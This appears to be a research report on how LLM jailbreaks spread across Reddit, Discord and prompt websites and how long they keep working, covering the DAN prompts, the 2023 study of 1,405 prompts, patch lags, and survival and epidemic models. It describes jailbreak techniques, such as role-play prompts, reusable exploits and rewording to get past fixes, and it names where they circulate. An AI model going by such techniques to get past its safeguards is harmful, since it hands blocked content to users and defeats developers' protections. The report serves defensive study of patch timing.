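# How fast a newly found jailbreak spreads and how long it keeps working

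## What counts as spreading, patching and ceasing to work

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, to produce content its safeguards should block. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for working malware, and often add filters. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. It answered 5.3% of their test questions about illegal activity when asked directly, 51.7% on average when they added a jailbreak prompt, and all of them with the most effective prompt. The share of test requests for which a jailbreak obtains the blocked content is called its attack success rate (ASR).

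People post jailbreaks online, other people copy them, and developers try to block them. A jailbreak reaches more users, and for longer, if it spreads quickly, the developer responds slowly and the technique keeps working after the response.

### Why one text can serve thousands

Most jailbreaks in circulation are reusable. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) splits a jailbreak prompt into an exploit, which is the wording that gets past the safeguards, and a payload, which is the harmful request itself. Prompts on sharing sites often end in a blank where users put their own payload. They can copy the exploit without the skill or the many attempts that finding it may have taken.

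A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that unlocks a whole class of blocked requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines it more strictly, as a procedure that is automatic or trivial for a person to carry out and that turns any question into one the model answers as fully as it would without safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, so it has fewer potential users.

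Measurements of spread and lifespan also depend on whether one counts prompts, which are exact texts, or techniques, which are ideas that many prompts can share. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 2022 and 2023 and sorted them into 131 groups by similarity of wording. These groups only approximate techniques, because two prompts can use the same idea with almost no wording in common.

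### The events and who can date them

Six events mark the course of a jailbreak, and outsiders can date few of them well.

| Event | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Usually nothing, unless the finder gives the date |
| First public post | The earliest copy anyone has found; an older one may exist |
| Wide copying | Copies on open platforms, once one has chosen how many count as "wide" |
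| The developer's awareness | Nothing, unless the developer or the person who reported the jailbreak gives the date |
| The fix | Sometimes an announcement; otherwise a change between two tests |
| The last success | Only the last success that somebody recorded |

The spread lag is the time from a jailbreak's first known posting to when it appears on other platforms or is widely copied. The patch lag is the time from when the developer learns of the jailbreak to when it blocks it in the deployed product. The lifetime is the time from the jailbreak's discovery to when it stops working. A fix doesn't always end the lifetime, because it can be partial. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a fix to the Claude Fable 5 model that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but not all.

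Software security has kept dated public records of flaws for much longer, and the same gaps appear there. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,758 software flaws with evidence that attackers had used them. They could date public disclosure for 98% and a patch for 15.7%, but they could not find when anyone informed the vendor, or when the vendor acknowledged the report, for any of the flaws. The exact time of discovery is also often unknown, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated methods for repairing software flaws. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 case also omits the day researchers at Amazon found the bypass and the day Anthropic heard of it, though it dates the model's release (9 June 2026), the government order that led the company to suspend it (12 June) and its return (1 July).

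When the date the developer learned of a jailbreak is missing, the obvious substitute is the date of the first public post, but the estimated patch lag may then be too long or too short. It is too long if the developer learned of the jailbreak some time after the post, and too short if somebody reported it privately before it became public.

For each prompt on JailbreakChat, a site where users voted on jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues used the day its net votes peaked as the start date. That suited their purpose, which was to simulate what a filter would face once a prompt had become popular. It would be useless for measuring spread lag, because much of the spreading is over by then.

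### Where a developer can act

A developer that runs its own model can intervene at several points, which differ in speed and in what they stop.

Closing an account cuts off one user immediately, but the jailbreak still works for everyone else. Clymer and colleagues' plan for a hypothetical developer therefore combines account closures with identity checks that make it harder to open a new account.

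Developers take hours or days to change the system prompt, the hidden instructions they place before every conversation. The clearest dated example concerns flattery rather than a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o too eager to please. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company describes changing the system prompt late on Sunday, two days after the update, and starting a full return to the earlier model on Monday. Returning to an earlier model is quick because that model already exists, so this case does not show how long it takes to train a new one.

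A classifier is a separate, smaller model that screens requests or answers. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of jailbreak attempts it misses. Developers can retrain the classifier in days to weeks without changing the main model; Piet and colleagues retrained theirs weekly in an experiment. Clymer and colleagues describe updates every 24 hours, but they chose that interval for a hypothetical developer and did not measure it. Retraining the main model is the slowest remedy, and Piet and colleagues say that the safety training of deployed models lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more.

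All of this assumes that the developer controls the running copy. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which covers models of this kind, acknowledges that the company can't add safeguards or revoke access after release. A business that hosts the model can put its own classifier in front of it, and the developer can publish a better version, but neither changes the copies other people have already downloaded.

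Ordinary software has a milder form of the same problem. In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, a 2021 study of flaws in encryption libraries, a flaw stays exploitable until the affected user installs the patch, and many users keep running old versions. Those users would benefit from updating, but someone who keeps a model because a jailbreak works on it has a reason not to update, so for that person the patch lag is indefinite.

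### Half-life

Jailbreaks fail at different times. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, is the usual tool for describing how long a whole set of them lasts. Security researchers already use it to study software flaws, and *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) cites earlier applications to Android and to many open-source projects.

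Let S(t) be the share of a set of jailbreaks that still work t weeks after discovery. Let λ be the hazard, the chance per week that a jailbreak still working stops working. If λ is constant, the set shrinks at every moment in proportion to what remains of it:

dS/dt = −λS

All the jailbreaks work at the start, so S(0) = 1, and the solution is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

The half-life t½ is the time at which S(t) equals one half. Solving for it gives

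t½ = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.693 / λ

In an invented example, a researcher follows ten jailbreaks for 20 weeks. Six stop working, after 2, 4, 5, 8, 12 and 15 weeks, and four still work when the study ends. With a constant hazard, the standard estimate of λ is the number of failures divided by the total working time observed. The six contribute 46 weeks and the other four 80, so λ = 6/126, or about 0.048 per week, and the half-life is about 14.6 weeks. A researcher who dropped the four survivors because their lifetimes are unknown would get λ = 6/46 and a half-life of 5.3 weeks. Each survivor lasted at least 20 weeks, so leaving them out makes jailbreaks look much shorter-lived than they are.

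Ablon faced the same problem in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND analysis of 207 exploits for software flaws. The flaws were zero-days, meaning the public did not yet know of them, and some were still secret when the data ended in 2016. Ablon included the still-secret flaws by using the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates survival without assuming a constant hazard. A quarter of the flaws became public within 1.51 years, and a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53. She also fitted an exponential curve, which gave an average life of 6.9 years. That curve assumes a constant hazard and would put the same two points at about 2.0 and 9.6 years, so it fits the long-lived flaws well but understates how many became public early. None of these figures applies to jailbreaks, because Ablon measured the time until a flaw became public, which is roughly when a jailbreak starts to spread.

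A constant hazard is also a doubtful assumption for jailbreaks, because developers often release fixes in batches. Shen and colleagues tested prompts from their 11 largest groups on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The mean attack success rate was 0.685 on the 1 March 2023 version, 0.671 on the 13 June version and 0.103 on the 6 November version. Most of the set failed together between the second and third versions. A half-life computed for such a set will not predict when the next drop comes.

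Some "survival" figures in the literature measure something other than time. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) defines a survival function over the number of attack strategies tried, where survival means the model's defence has held. Its curves show how much effort an attacker needs and can't be converted into days.

### Unit, threshold and model

A half-life means little until one has stated what failed, by what standard and on which model.

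Counting prompts gives different results from counting techniques, because a developer can block a prompt's exact text and leave its technique usable. When Shen and colleagues lightly reworded prompts that the November version mostly resisted, the mean attack success rate rose from 0.103 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the method of rewording. Many of the exact texts had stopped working, but several of the techniques behind them had not. Developers can also target the technique. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested defences that start from a single observed jailbreak per strategy, automatically generate variants of it and train on those. Generating more variants generally improved the defences. A prompt's half-life will therefore usually be shorter than its technique's, by an amount that depends on how broadly the developer patches.

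How many prompts count as having stopped working depends on the threshold. In the same test, 39 of the 55 prompts (70.9%) fell below an ASR of 0.1 on the November version, though the most effective prompt still reached 0.477. If the standard were zero successes, the number of failures could only be lower. A prompt with an ASR of 0.09 counts as a failure under the looser standard, yet a user who tries it ten times has about a 61% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. A success rate of zero is hard to establish, because thirty refusals in a row are still compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

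The choice of model may matter more than either. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same data with the same safety training and varied only the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run. They then looked for the best of 91 attack templates on each model. When only the safety training had a new seed, the same template was best for both models in 67% of pairs. That fell to 27% when the original training had a new seed. A jailbreak may therefore no longer be the best attack on a new model even if nobody has patched it. The models tested had a billion parameters or fewer, and the effect may be weaker or stronger in much larger commercial models. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) found that even a single model's resistance shifts with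 the personality that a system prompt gives it.

### Failures between tests, and jailbreaks nobody saw

Researchers rarely see the moment a jailbreak stops working. They usually know only that it worked in one test and failed in the next, which statisticians call interval censoring. For example, the versions of GPT-3.5 dated 13 June and 6 November 2023 are 146 days apart. Suppose somebody posted a prompt on 1 May 2023 that worked on the June version and failed on the November one. It stopped working somewhere between 43 and 189 days after it was posted. The midpoint, 116 days, is a convenient guess, but an average of many such guesses can look much more exact than the tests behind it. Only more frequent tests would narrow the range.

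Coarse dates cause the same trouble on a smaller scale. When two events share a calendar date, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy treat the gap as between −1 and +1 day, with the order unknown, rather than as zero. They also found 1,041 flaws whose recorded date of first exploitation was a day when a catalogue listed or imported a backlog, so those dates show when the catalogue was updated rather than when exploitation began. A jailbreak collection has the same defect wherever it dates a prompt by when a researcher downloaded it.

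Selection bias is harder to repair, because every public collection leaves out the jailbreaks that their finders kept to themselves. Developers have fewer chances to notice these, so they probably last longer, and a half-life calculated from public posts would be too short for jailbreaks in general. Collections also miss short-lived prompts, which pushes the estimate up. Someone who searches a forum once a month will find nearly every jailbreak that circulated for a year but overlook many that lasted a week. Some posted prompts never worked at all, and unless researchers test them early, they can't be distinguished from jailbreaks that a developer has fixed. Ablon, whose 207 exploits came from one private group, would generalise her results only to similar datasets. The same limit applies to jailbreaks, and researchers cannot tell from a public collection alone which of these errors is larger.

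## How 1,405 jailbreak prompts spread across Reddit, Discord and websites in 2023

The best-known jailbreak of ChatGPT's first months was a role-play prompt that asked the chatbot to answer as DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character free of OpenAI's rules. Users posted successive versions on Reddit. *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in the meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, traces the first version to a user named Seabout, who posted it on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT on 15 December 2022, but Kotaku and Business Insider credit a user named walkerspider. His screenshot shows the date 14 December, but ChatGPT supplied that date while playing the character, and Slashdot describes it as wrong. Walkerspider told Business Insider that he got the idea on r/ChatGPT, where other users were already making "evil" versions of the chatbot. The technique was therefore older than the DAN text, but by no more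 than about two weeks, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

Vice covered the versions of February 2023 as they came out.

| Version | First known post on Reddit | Dated by |
|---|---|---|
| Original DAN | 15 December 2022, possibly a day earlier | Know Your Meme, Kotaku |
| DAN 2.0 | 16 December 2022 | Know Your Meme |
| DAN 3.0 | 9 January 2023 | Know Your Meme |
| DAN 5.0 | 4 February 2023 | Know Your Meme, Vice |
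| DAN 6.0 and SAM ("Simple DAN") | 7 February 2023 | Vice |

How quickly a jailbreak spreads depends on whether one follows the technique or a single version. The earliest tweet about DAN that Know Your Meme records is from 26 January 2023, 42 days after the first Reddit post, and it drew fewer than ten likes. Version 5.0 reached Twitter within a day, in a tweet that got almost 7,300 likes in its first day. CNBC (2023) reported on it on 6 February, and Futurism wrote about SAM on the day of its release. Later versions had an audience that already knew the name. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) counted five jailbreak-related terms in 56,409 posts from r/ChatGPT and 9,815 from r/OpenAI, and found that by March DAN had become the main topic among those terms on both subreddits.

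### Did OpenAI patch DAN?

Users often said that OpenAI had patched the latest version, but the evidence for any particular patch is weak. Know Your Meme states that OpenAI cracked down around the time of DAN 3.0 but offers no test to support this. On 6 February, users of r/ChatGPT wondered whether OpenAI was training the model to stop responding to the name "DAN". Vice wrote that OpenAI appeared to have added filters by 7 February, but the company declined to comment. When Vice tried the prompt, ChatGPT agreed to play DAN and then refused two requests. A new filter could have caused those refusals, or the prompt might have failed on the same requests a week earlier.

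CNBC's *ChatGPT’s ‘jailbreak’ tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* warned early on that the prompt didn't always work. Chatbots vary their answers to identical requests, so several refusals in a row can be due to chance. If a prompt succeeds 70% of the time and 1,000 people each try it three times, about 27 of them will get three refusals, and some of those will post that OpenAI has blocked the prompt.

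Running the same jailbreak text with the same requests many times before and after the supposed fix would give better evidence. Nobody seems to have published such a test for these weeks, and Shen and colleagues' retests start with a model version dated 1 March 2023. OpenAI may well have changed something, and a commentator quoted by Business Insider believed the company was using people's queries to build its guardrails. But neither the date OpenAI learned of DAN nor the date of any fix is public, so the patch lag is unknown.

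### Collecting the prompts

Shen and colleagues tracked many such prompts at once, using a collection from 14 sources that covers December 2022 to December 2023.

The researchers gathered 168,687 posts from three subreddits where users often discussed ChatGPT: r/ChatGPT, r/ChatGPTPromptGenius and r/ChatGPTJailbreak. The posts dated from the creation of each subreddit to 30 November 2023. In the first two subreddits, the researchers treated a post as a possible jailbreak if its author had tagged it as one, and in r/ChatGPTJailbreak they considered every post. A program then extracted the prompts, using the standard formats in which users share them, and two of the researchers checked each result.

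Discord is a chat platform whose communities, called servers, admit people by invitation. The researchers searched a public directory of servers for "ChatGPT", looked through the 20 results with the most members and found six with channels for collecting prompts. They took every post in those channels up to 25 December 2023. They also used two existing datasets and three websites: AIPRM, which supplies prompts through a browser extension; FlowGPT, where users share prompts of all kinds; and JailbreakChat.

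| Platform | Sources | Jailbreak prompts | Share of all jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 subreddits | 425 | 30% |
| Discord | 6 servers | 469 | 33% |
| Websites | AIPRM, FlowGPT, JailbreakChat | 509 | 36% |
| Existing datasets | 2 | 2 | 0.1% |

The full collection contained 15,140 prompts, of which 1,405 (9.3%) were labelled as jailbreaks, mostly by the platforms' own users. To check the labels, three people independently labelled a random sample of 200 supposed jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts. Their agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa measures only how well the three agreed with one another, not what share of the users' labels they upheld.

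Piet and colleagues later re-examined 3,219 supposed jailbreaks from the released data. After removing duplicates, they had 2,674, of which only 938 (35%) were universal jailbreaks. The others included role-play written for a single purpose, harmful questions with no jailbreak attached and notes on how to use a prompt. The 35% is not an accuracy rate for the original study, because Piet and colleagues used a larger set of entries and a stricter standard. Still, a count of posts labelled "jailbreak" overstates how many reusable jailbreaks were in circulation.

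### Sorting them into groups

To follow a prompt as people edited and reposted it, Shen and colleagues linked prompts with similar text. For every pair, they calculated the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. They converted the distances into similarity scores and linked two prompts if their score exceeded 0.5. This linked 0.457% of the 986,310 possible pairs among the 1,405 prompts, or about 4,500 pairs.

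They then divided this network into groups with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for a division with high modularity. Modularity compares the links inside groups with the number one would expect if the same prompts were linked at random:

Q = Σ [ L_c / m − (k_c / 2m)² ]

The sum runs over all groups, where m is the total number of links, L_c is the number of links inside group c, and k_c is the number of link ends attached to its members. This network is weighted, so similarity scores replace the counts. The researchers tried four algorithms and kept the one that gave the highest Q.

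This produced 131 groups, about nine in ten of which contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small groups came from two accounts, appeared in two sources and had 42 days between their first and last posts. The larger groups averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread further and attract more variants, while prompts that fail to spread disappear quickly.

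Part of this difference would arise even if every group circulated for the same length of time, because larger groups have more chances of an early or late post. If n posts fall at random over a period of T days, the average time between the first and last is T(n − 1)/(n + 1). Over 300 days, three posts would span 150 days on average and forty posts would span 285. Group size also affects the number of sources, since a group of two prompts can't appear in seven places unless somebody reposts the identical text.

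### The 23-day lag

Shen and colleagues found that prompts generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord. They tended to reach websites last, on average 23 days after first appearing on either platform.

The researchers' earliest and most widespread group, which they named "Basic", contains DAN and its close variants. Its first prompt in the data appeared on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on 8 January 2023, and variants began to appear on other subreddits or Discord channels 32 days later, on 9 February. But according to the press reports, DAN was already on r/ChatGPT on 15 December 2022, so the data place its origin in the wrong subreddit and at least 24 days late. The prompts that the researchers extracted from r/ChatGPT begin only in February 2023, possibly because they selected posts there by tag and early posters may not have used the tags.

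The spread over the 32 days also wasn't steady. The second date falls five days after the release of DAN 5.0, in the week when CNBC, Vice and others were writing about it. Most of the 32 days came before that publicity, and a new version with a larger audience may explain the spread better than the old text passing slowly from one forum to another.

The 23-day average could be far from the typical lag, because one slow group may account for much of it. Shen and colleagues don't report a median or a range. The "Anarchy" group, whose prompts push the model towards amoral answers, started on Discord and took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit, apparently because some users asked others not to repost the prompts. Two of the 11 large groups appeared only on FlowGPT, so they have no lag to measure. If the average covers the other nine, which is a guess, their lags add up to 207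 days. "Anarchy" contributes 109 of those days, and the remaining eight groups would average about 12 days each.

Some of the delay also came from how and when the websites were set up. Fortune (2023) reports that Alex Albert created JailbreakChat in early 2023 and filled it partly with prompts he had seen on Reddit and other forums. Any prompt he copied from Reddit had already appeared there, and no prompt could appear on his site before the site existed.

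Because of the missing posts, the measured lag is too short if a prompt was on Reddit or Discord before the researchers' first copy, and too long if a website outside the three had an earlier copy. Counting DAN's December post, for example, would add 24 days to the lag of the "Basic" group and nearly three days to an average over nine groups. Whoever wrote a prompt presumably tried it before sharing it, so even the first post is later than the first use.

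The collection's largest gap is private channels. It has no direct messages, and its six Discord servers were all large enough to rank in the top 20 of a public directory. It also leaves out Telegram and 4chan, and includes nothing collected directly from Twitter, where DAN 5.0 gained thousands of likes within a day of being posted. A study of these 14 sources would have missed that version's fastest documented jump between platforms.

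### The accounts behind the posts

Of the 7,308 accounts in the data, 803 shared at least one jailbreak prompt, and 632 of those (78.7%) shared only one. Another 28 (3.5%) kept refining and sharing prompts for more than 100 days. They averaged nine prompts each, or about 250 in total, compared with 632 from the one-time sharers.

The most productive user shared 36 jailbreak prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, from February to October 2023, and quickly adapted prompts written for GPT-3.5 to work on GPT-4 and Google's Bard. On one Discord server, Spreadsheet Warriors, three accounts posted all 61 jailbreak prompts found there.

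Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs did most of the sharing. The figures are consistent with this, but they count accounts rather than people, so someone with different names on Reddit and Discord may be counted as two one-time sharers. The 79 prompts from JailbreakChat had no account data. The counts also don't show whether someone wrote a prompt or copied it.

Counts of copies also don't measure readership. On 5 February 2023, one tweet about DAN got about five likes in a day, while the tweet about version 5.0 got almost 7,300, yet each would count as one repost. A developer could better estimate how many people have a prompt from views or uses than from the number of copies, but the study collected neither.

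### The move to websites, or to one website

From December 2022 to August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreak prompts. Shen and colleagues report that websites supplied more than 75% from September. They attribute the change to sites that let users package a prompt with a model and offer both as a service, while people used Reddit and Discord more for promotion.

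All the website prompts in these data from after June 2023 come from FlowGPT. The last prompts from JailbreakChat date from May and the last from AIPRM from June. FlowGPT provided 405 of the 509 website prompts over the whole period, so the finding reflects the growth of one site.

It is also unclear how many of the FlowGPT prompts were jailbreaks in the sense relevant to this report. When Piet and colleagues relabelled the released data, they discarded 1,036 entries, all from FlowGPT, as single-purpose role-play, typically long stories meant to draw out explicit content. The original study also suggests role-play was common there, since the most distinctive words of the two groups found only on FlowGPT include "explicit", "char", "rpg" and "player". In one test, a prompt from one of these groups gave ChatGPT a sexual role so narrow that it refused to write campaign emails, which it had written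 without the prompt. Some of the apparent migration may therefore be different people arriving with a different purpose.

The other platforms were also shrinking within the sample. Three of the six Discord servers yielded no prompts after September 2023, and one of those yielded none after April. Their members may have stopped sharing jailbreaks or moved to servers outside the study. Reddit collection ended on 30 November, which automatically raised the websites' share in December. The monthly totals may also be small. The reported share of 75.472% equals 40 out of 53, the smallest whole numbers that give it. If that month's total was 53, each prompt changed the share by nearly two percentage points.

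The change still affects how to interpret the 23-day lag, because the two groups found only on FlowGPT, "Exception" and "Narrative", were also the latest of the 11 large groups to emerge. Someone watching Reddit and Discord would have had an average of 23 days' notice of the earlier groups, but no notice of these two.

### Online for 240 days

Shen and colleagues identified five prompts with an attack success rate above 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and noted that the earliest had "persisted online for over 240 days". The 240 days measure how long people could find the prompt online, not how long it worked. The success rates come from tests on fixed versions of the models dated March 2023, so they don't show whether the prompts worked on later versions. Most of the tested prompts had largely stopped working by the November version.

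Jailbreak posts stay online after the prompts stop working, because nobody has much reason to take them down. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, describes a criminal forum post that advertised a free ChatGPT jailbreak and had been active since 2023. Bitsight, a security company, found it during research that ran from July 2025 to July 2026, so the post had stayed up for at least a year and a half, even if the prompt stopped working in its first month.

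Users may also stop posting a prompt that still works because they lose interest or prefer a newer one. No new prompts appeared in the "Basic" group after 11 October 2023, and Shen and colleagues suggest that continued patching by developers may be the reason. The November version came too late to have caused this, but earlier fixes might have, or users might have moved on to the longer prompts that came after DAN.

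### Measurements since 2023

Nobody appears to have published comparable measurements of spread lag since the 2023 ones. More recent work covers other questions.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) measured how complex jailbreaks were in real conversations from jailbreak communities and general chatbot platforms, rather than how they spread. Several of its datasets were too concentrated in time to show change, and two had no dates. Any study of spread would have the same problem.

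Piet and colleagues came closer, with 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat from 26 February to 27 December 2023. In their simulation, half of the choices favoured prompts with the most votes, as a novice might, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. Nobody has checked these assumptions against actual use. A researcher could get a better measurement from the archive itself by estimating when each prompt arrived on the site and matching it to the earliest copy on Reddit or Discord. The archived copies are 1.6 days apart on average, though unevenly spaced.

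IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* summarises a report by Open Measures, a company that tracks activity across fringe platforms. According to the report, people now discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord, sell them on Telegram and promote them on X (formerly Twitter). The report's author, Ryan Aliapoulios, sees X as a gateway to the other platforms, but said this was more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data. Stevens says jailbreaks also circulate on hacking forums, in direct messages and on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In June 2026 the security company ZeroFox reported that a user of the dark-web forum Exploit had said Telegram channels and bots were selling cheap jailbreak prompts.

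These accounts come from firms that sell monitoring, and none gives the dates when a jailbreak first appeared on two platforms, which are needed to calculate a lag. If the firms are right about where the activity is, much of it now takes place in channels that the 2023 study did not sample, so the study's 23-day figure may be a poor guide to how fast a jailbreak spreads today.

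## What diffusion and epidemic models say about reach before a patch

The dates of copies show where a jailbreak had arrived, but a developer deciding how urgently to respond needs to know how many people will be using it by a given day. Marketing researchers and epidemiologists have long had equations for predicting this kind of spread. Nobody appears to have published a version fitted to data on jailbreak sharing, so the rates in any worked example are guesses, but the equations can still show which quantities matter most.

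### A curve borrowed from marketing

Frank Bass set out his model of how new products spread in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on sales of eleven products. He assumed that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many people have already bought. For a jailbreak, let F be the share of its eventual users who have it at time t. Then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

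The factor 1 − F is the share who don't have it yet. Each of them has a chance p per day of finding it independently, for instance through a news article, and a further chance qF of copying it from someone who already has it. Copying adds little at first because F is small. It then speeds up, and slows again as the pool of people without the jailbreak runs out. If F starts at zero, the solution is

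F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t))

and new users arrive fastest at time ln(q/p)/(p + q).

If p is 0.01 and q is 0.4 per day, adoption peaks near day 9, when about a tenth of all eventual users pick up the jailbreak in a single day. The jailbreak reaches 1.2% of eventual users by day 1, 29% by day 7 and 97.5% by day 18. A patch would therefore prevent nearly all adoption on day 1 but almost none on day 18.

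*Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing notes, gives typical averages of 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and 0.38 to 0.53 for q, so both invented rates are ordinary for a product. But marketers usually fit the model to yearly sales, and no measurement justifies using the same numbers as daily rates. The results also depend heavily on the rates chosen. With these, the jailbreak would reach almost everyone within 23 days, the average time prompts took to reach websites in 2023. That may be much too fast for a typical prompt of that year.

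| p per day | q per day | Reached by day 1 | By day 7 | By day 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 1.2% | 29% | 97.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.1% | 4% | 77% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.1% | 14% | 67% |
| 0.074 | 0 | 7% | 40% | 74% |

If q is zero, nobody copies anyone else, and people hear of the jailbreak only from outside sources. With p at 0.074, the jailbreak reaches 49% of its eventual users by day 9, as it does with the original rates, but it reaches about six times as many on day 1. A patch on day 1 therefore prevents fewer people from getting the jailbreak when it spreads by publicity than when it spreads by copying, even if both routes would have reached half the audience at the same time.

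A developer that could count a jailbreak's users might estimate the rates directly. *The Bass Model*, a teaching text on marketing, gives a version for counts taken at regular intervals:

n(t) = [p + (q/N) N(t − 1)] [N − N(t − 1)]

Here n(t) is the number of new users in period t, N(t − 1) is the total through the previous period, and N is the eventual number of users. A regression can estimate p, q and N from four observations. Four days of counts would still be little help in estimating N, because early growth looks much the same whether the eventual audience is ten thousand or a million, and a quick patch would end the series before the difference showed.

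The Bass model also cannot represent a jailbreak that fails to spread, because it predicts that everyone in the market eventually adopts, as Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012) point out in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*. Most of the prompt groups that Shen and colleagues found stayed small, so an analyst who fitted Bass curves only to famous jailbreaks would overestimate how far a new one was likely to spread.

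### What an epidemic threshold means for a jailbreak

The susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model of infectious disease, which goes back to work by Kermack and McKendrick in 1927, does allow an outbreak to fail. It divides a population of N people into those who can catch the disease (S), those who have it and can pass it on (I), and those who have recovered (R). For a jailbreak, these would be the people who might use it but don't have it, the people sharing it, and the people who have stopped sharing it. *EpidemIQs* (2025), a paper on AI systems that build epidemic models, gives the standard equations:

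dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the number of people to whom one sharer passes the jailbreak per day while nearly everyone still lacks it. The recovery rate γ is the chance per day that a sharer stops. A sharer therefore stays active for 1/γ days on average and passes the jailbreak to

R0 = β/γ

people. If R0 is below 1, each round of sharing is smaller than the last and the jailbreak dies out. If R0 is above 1, sharing grows until S falls below N/R0, after which too few people are left for it to keep growing.

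Suppose each sharer passes a jailbreak to 0.4 people per day and remains active for five days. R0 is then 2, and if the spread doesn't die out early, it reaches about 80% of the population. If sharers lost interest after two days, R0 would be 0.8, and a jailbreak that started with one sharer would reach an average of five people, including that sharer, because the expected total is 1/(1 − R0). Shortening the sharing period or reducing the audience for each post could push R0 below 1.

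Stopping a disease with an R0 of 2 by vaccination means immunising half the population, but a developer that runs its own model can end everybody's access to a jailbreak with one change. This works just as well when R0 is far above 1, as long as the developer acts early. In the example with R0 of 2, the number of active sharers doubles about every three and a half days at first. A hundred sharers would become 122 after one day and about 3,700 after 18, if the audience were large enough. Spread before a patch therefore depends on the growth rate multiplied by the patch lag. R0 alone doesn't determine this, because two jailbreaks can have the same R0 while one spreads in hours and the other in months.

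The comparison also fails after the patch. Recovery from many diseases leaves people immune, but people who have used a jailbreak remain interested in the next one and know where to look for it, as the audience for successive versions of DAN did. The SIRS model, an epidemic model in which recovered people become susceptible again, fits this behaviour better.

People also choose whether to use a jailbreak. Goel, Watts and Goldstein contrast email viruses, which spread without their victims' consent, with products that somebody must decide to adopt and pass on. Shen and colleagues found that comments under jailbreak posts often discussed whether the prompt worked. Some readers may wait until several others have confirmed that it does. The SIR model can't represent this because it gives every contact the same independent chance of transmission. Sociologists represent such behavior with threshold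 models, in which a person adopts something only after enough others have.

### Does broadcast or person-to-person copying dominate?

The simple SIR model treats everyone as equally well connected, but one post on a large account can reach more people than a long chain of private messages. Goel, Watts and Goldstein found little sign of long chains in their 2012 study of adoption in seven online settings, including links to news stories and videos on Twitter, a paid calling service and a charity campaign by Yahoo!. Each participant in the charity campaign had a personal link, so the researchers could trace recruitment even by email. In every setting, at least 73% of independent adopters led nobody else to adopt, and between 94% and 99% of all adoptions were either independent or one step away from an independent adopter.

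None of the seven settings produced a large epidemic, but such epidemics may have been too rare to show up. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, therefore examined about a billion cases in which somebody introduced a news story, video, image or petition to Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. For each case, they built a tree that linked everyone who posted the item to the account they had probably got it from. They estimate that about 95% of these links are correct.

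To describe the shape of a tree, they used structural virality, the average number of steps between any two people in it:

ν = [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ d_ij

Here n is the number of people, d_ij is the number of steps between people i and j, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. If 100 people copy one post directly, ν is just under 2, because nearly every pair is two steps apart, connected through the original poster. If the same 101 people pass the post along a chain, each to the next, ν is 34.

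Only about one tree in 4,000 contained 100 people or more. These large trees took almost every shape between a pure broadcast and a long series of branches, but most were closer to a broadcast. The median ν for images and videos stayed below 3 even in trees of 10,000 posts. For petitions it was between 7 and 8, and for news it rose from about 3 in trees of 100 posts to almost 8 in trees of 3,000. Tree size had little correlation with virality (0.2 for news, 0.04 for petitions and about zero for images and videos). Goel, Anderson and colleagues conclude that popularity depends largely on the size of the biggest single broadcast.

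They also compared growth over time in a sample of trees with 100 to 1,000 posts. The most and least viral trees had growth curves of almost the same shape. So even if a developer's daily counts for a jailbreak were perfect and closely followed a Bass curve, they wouldn't show that users were copying it from one another.

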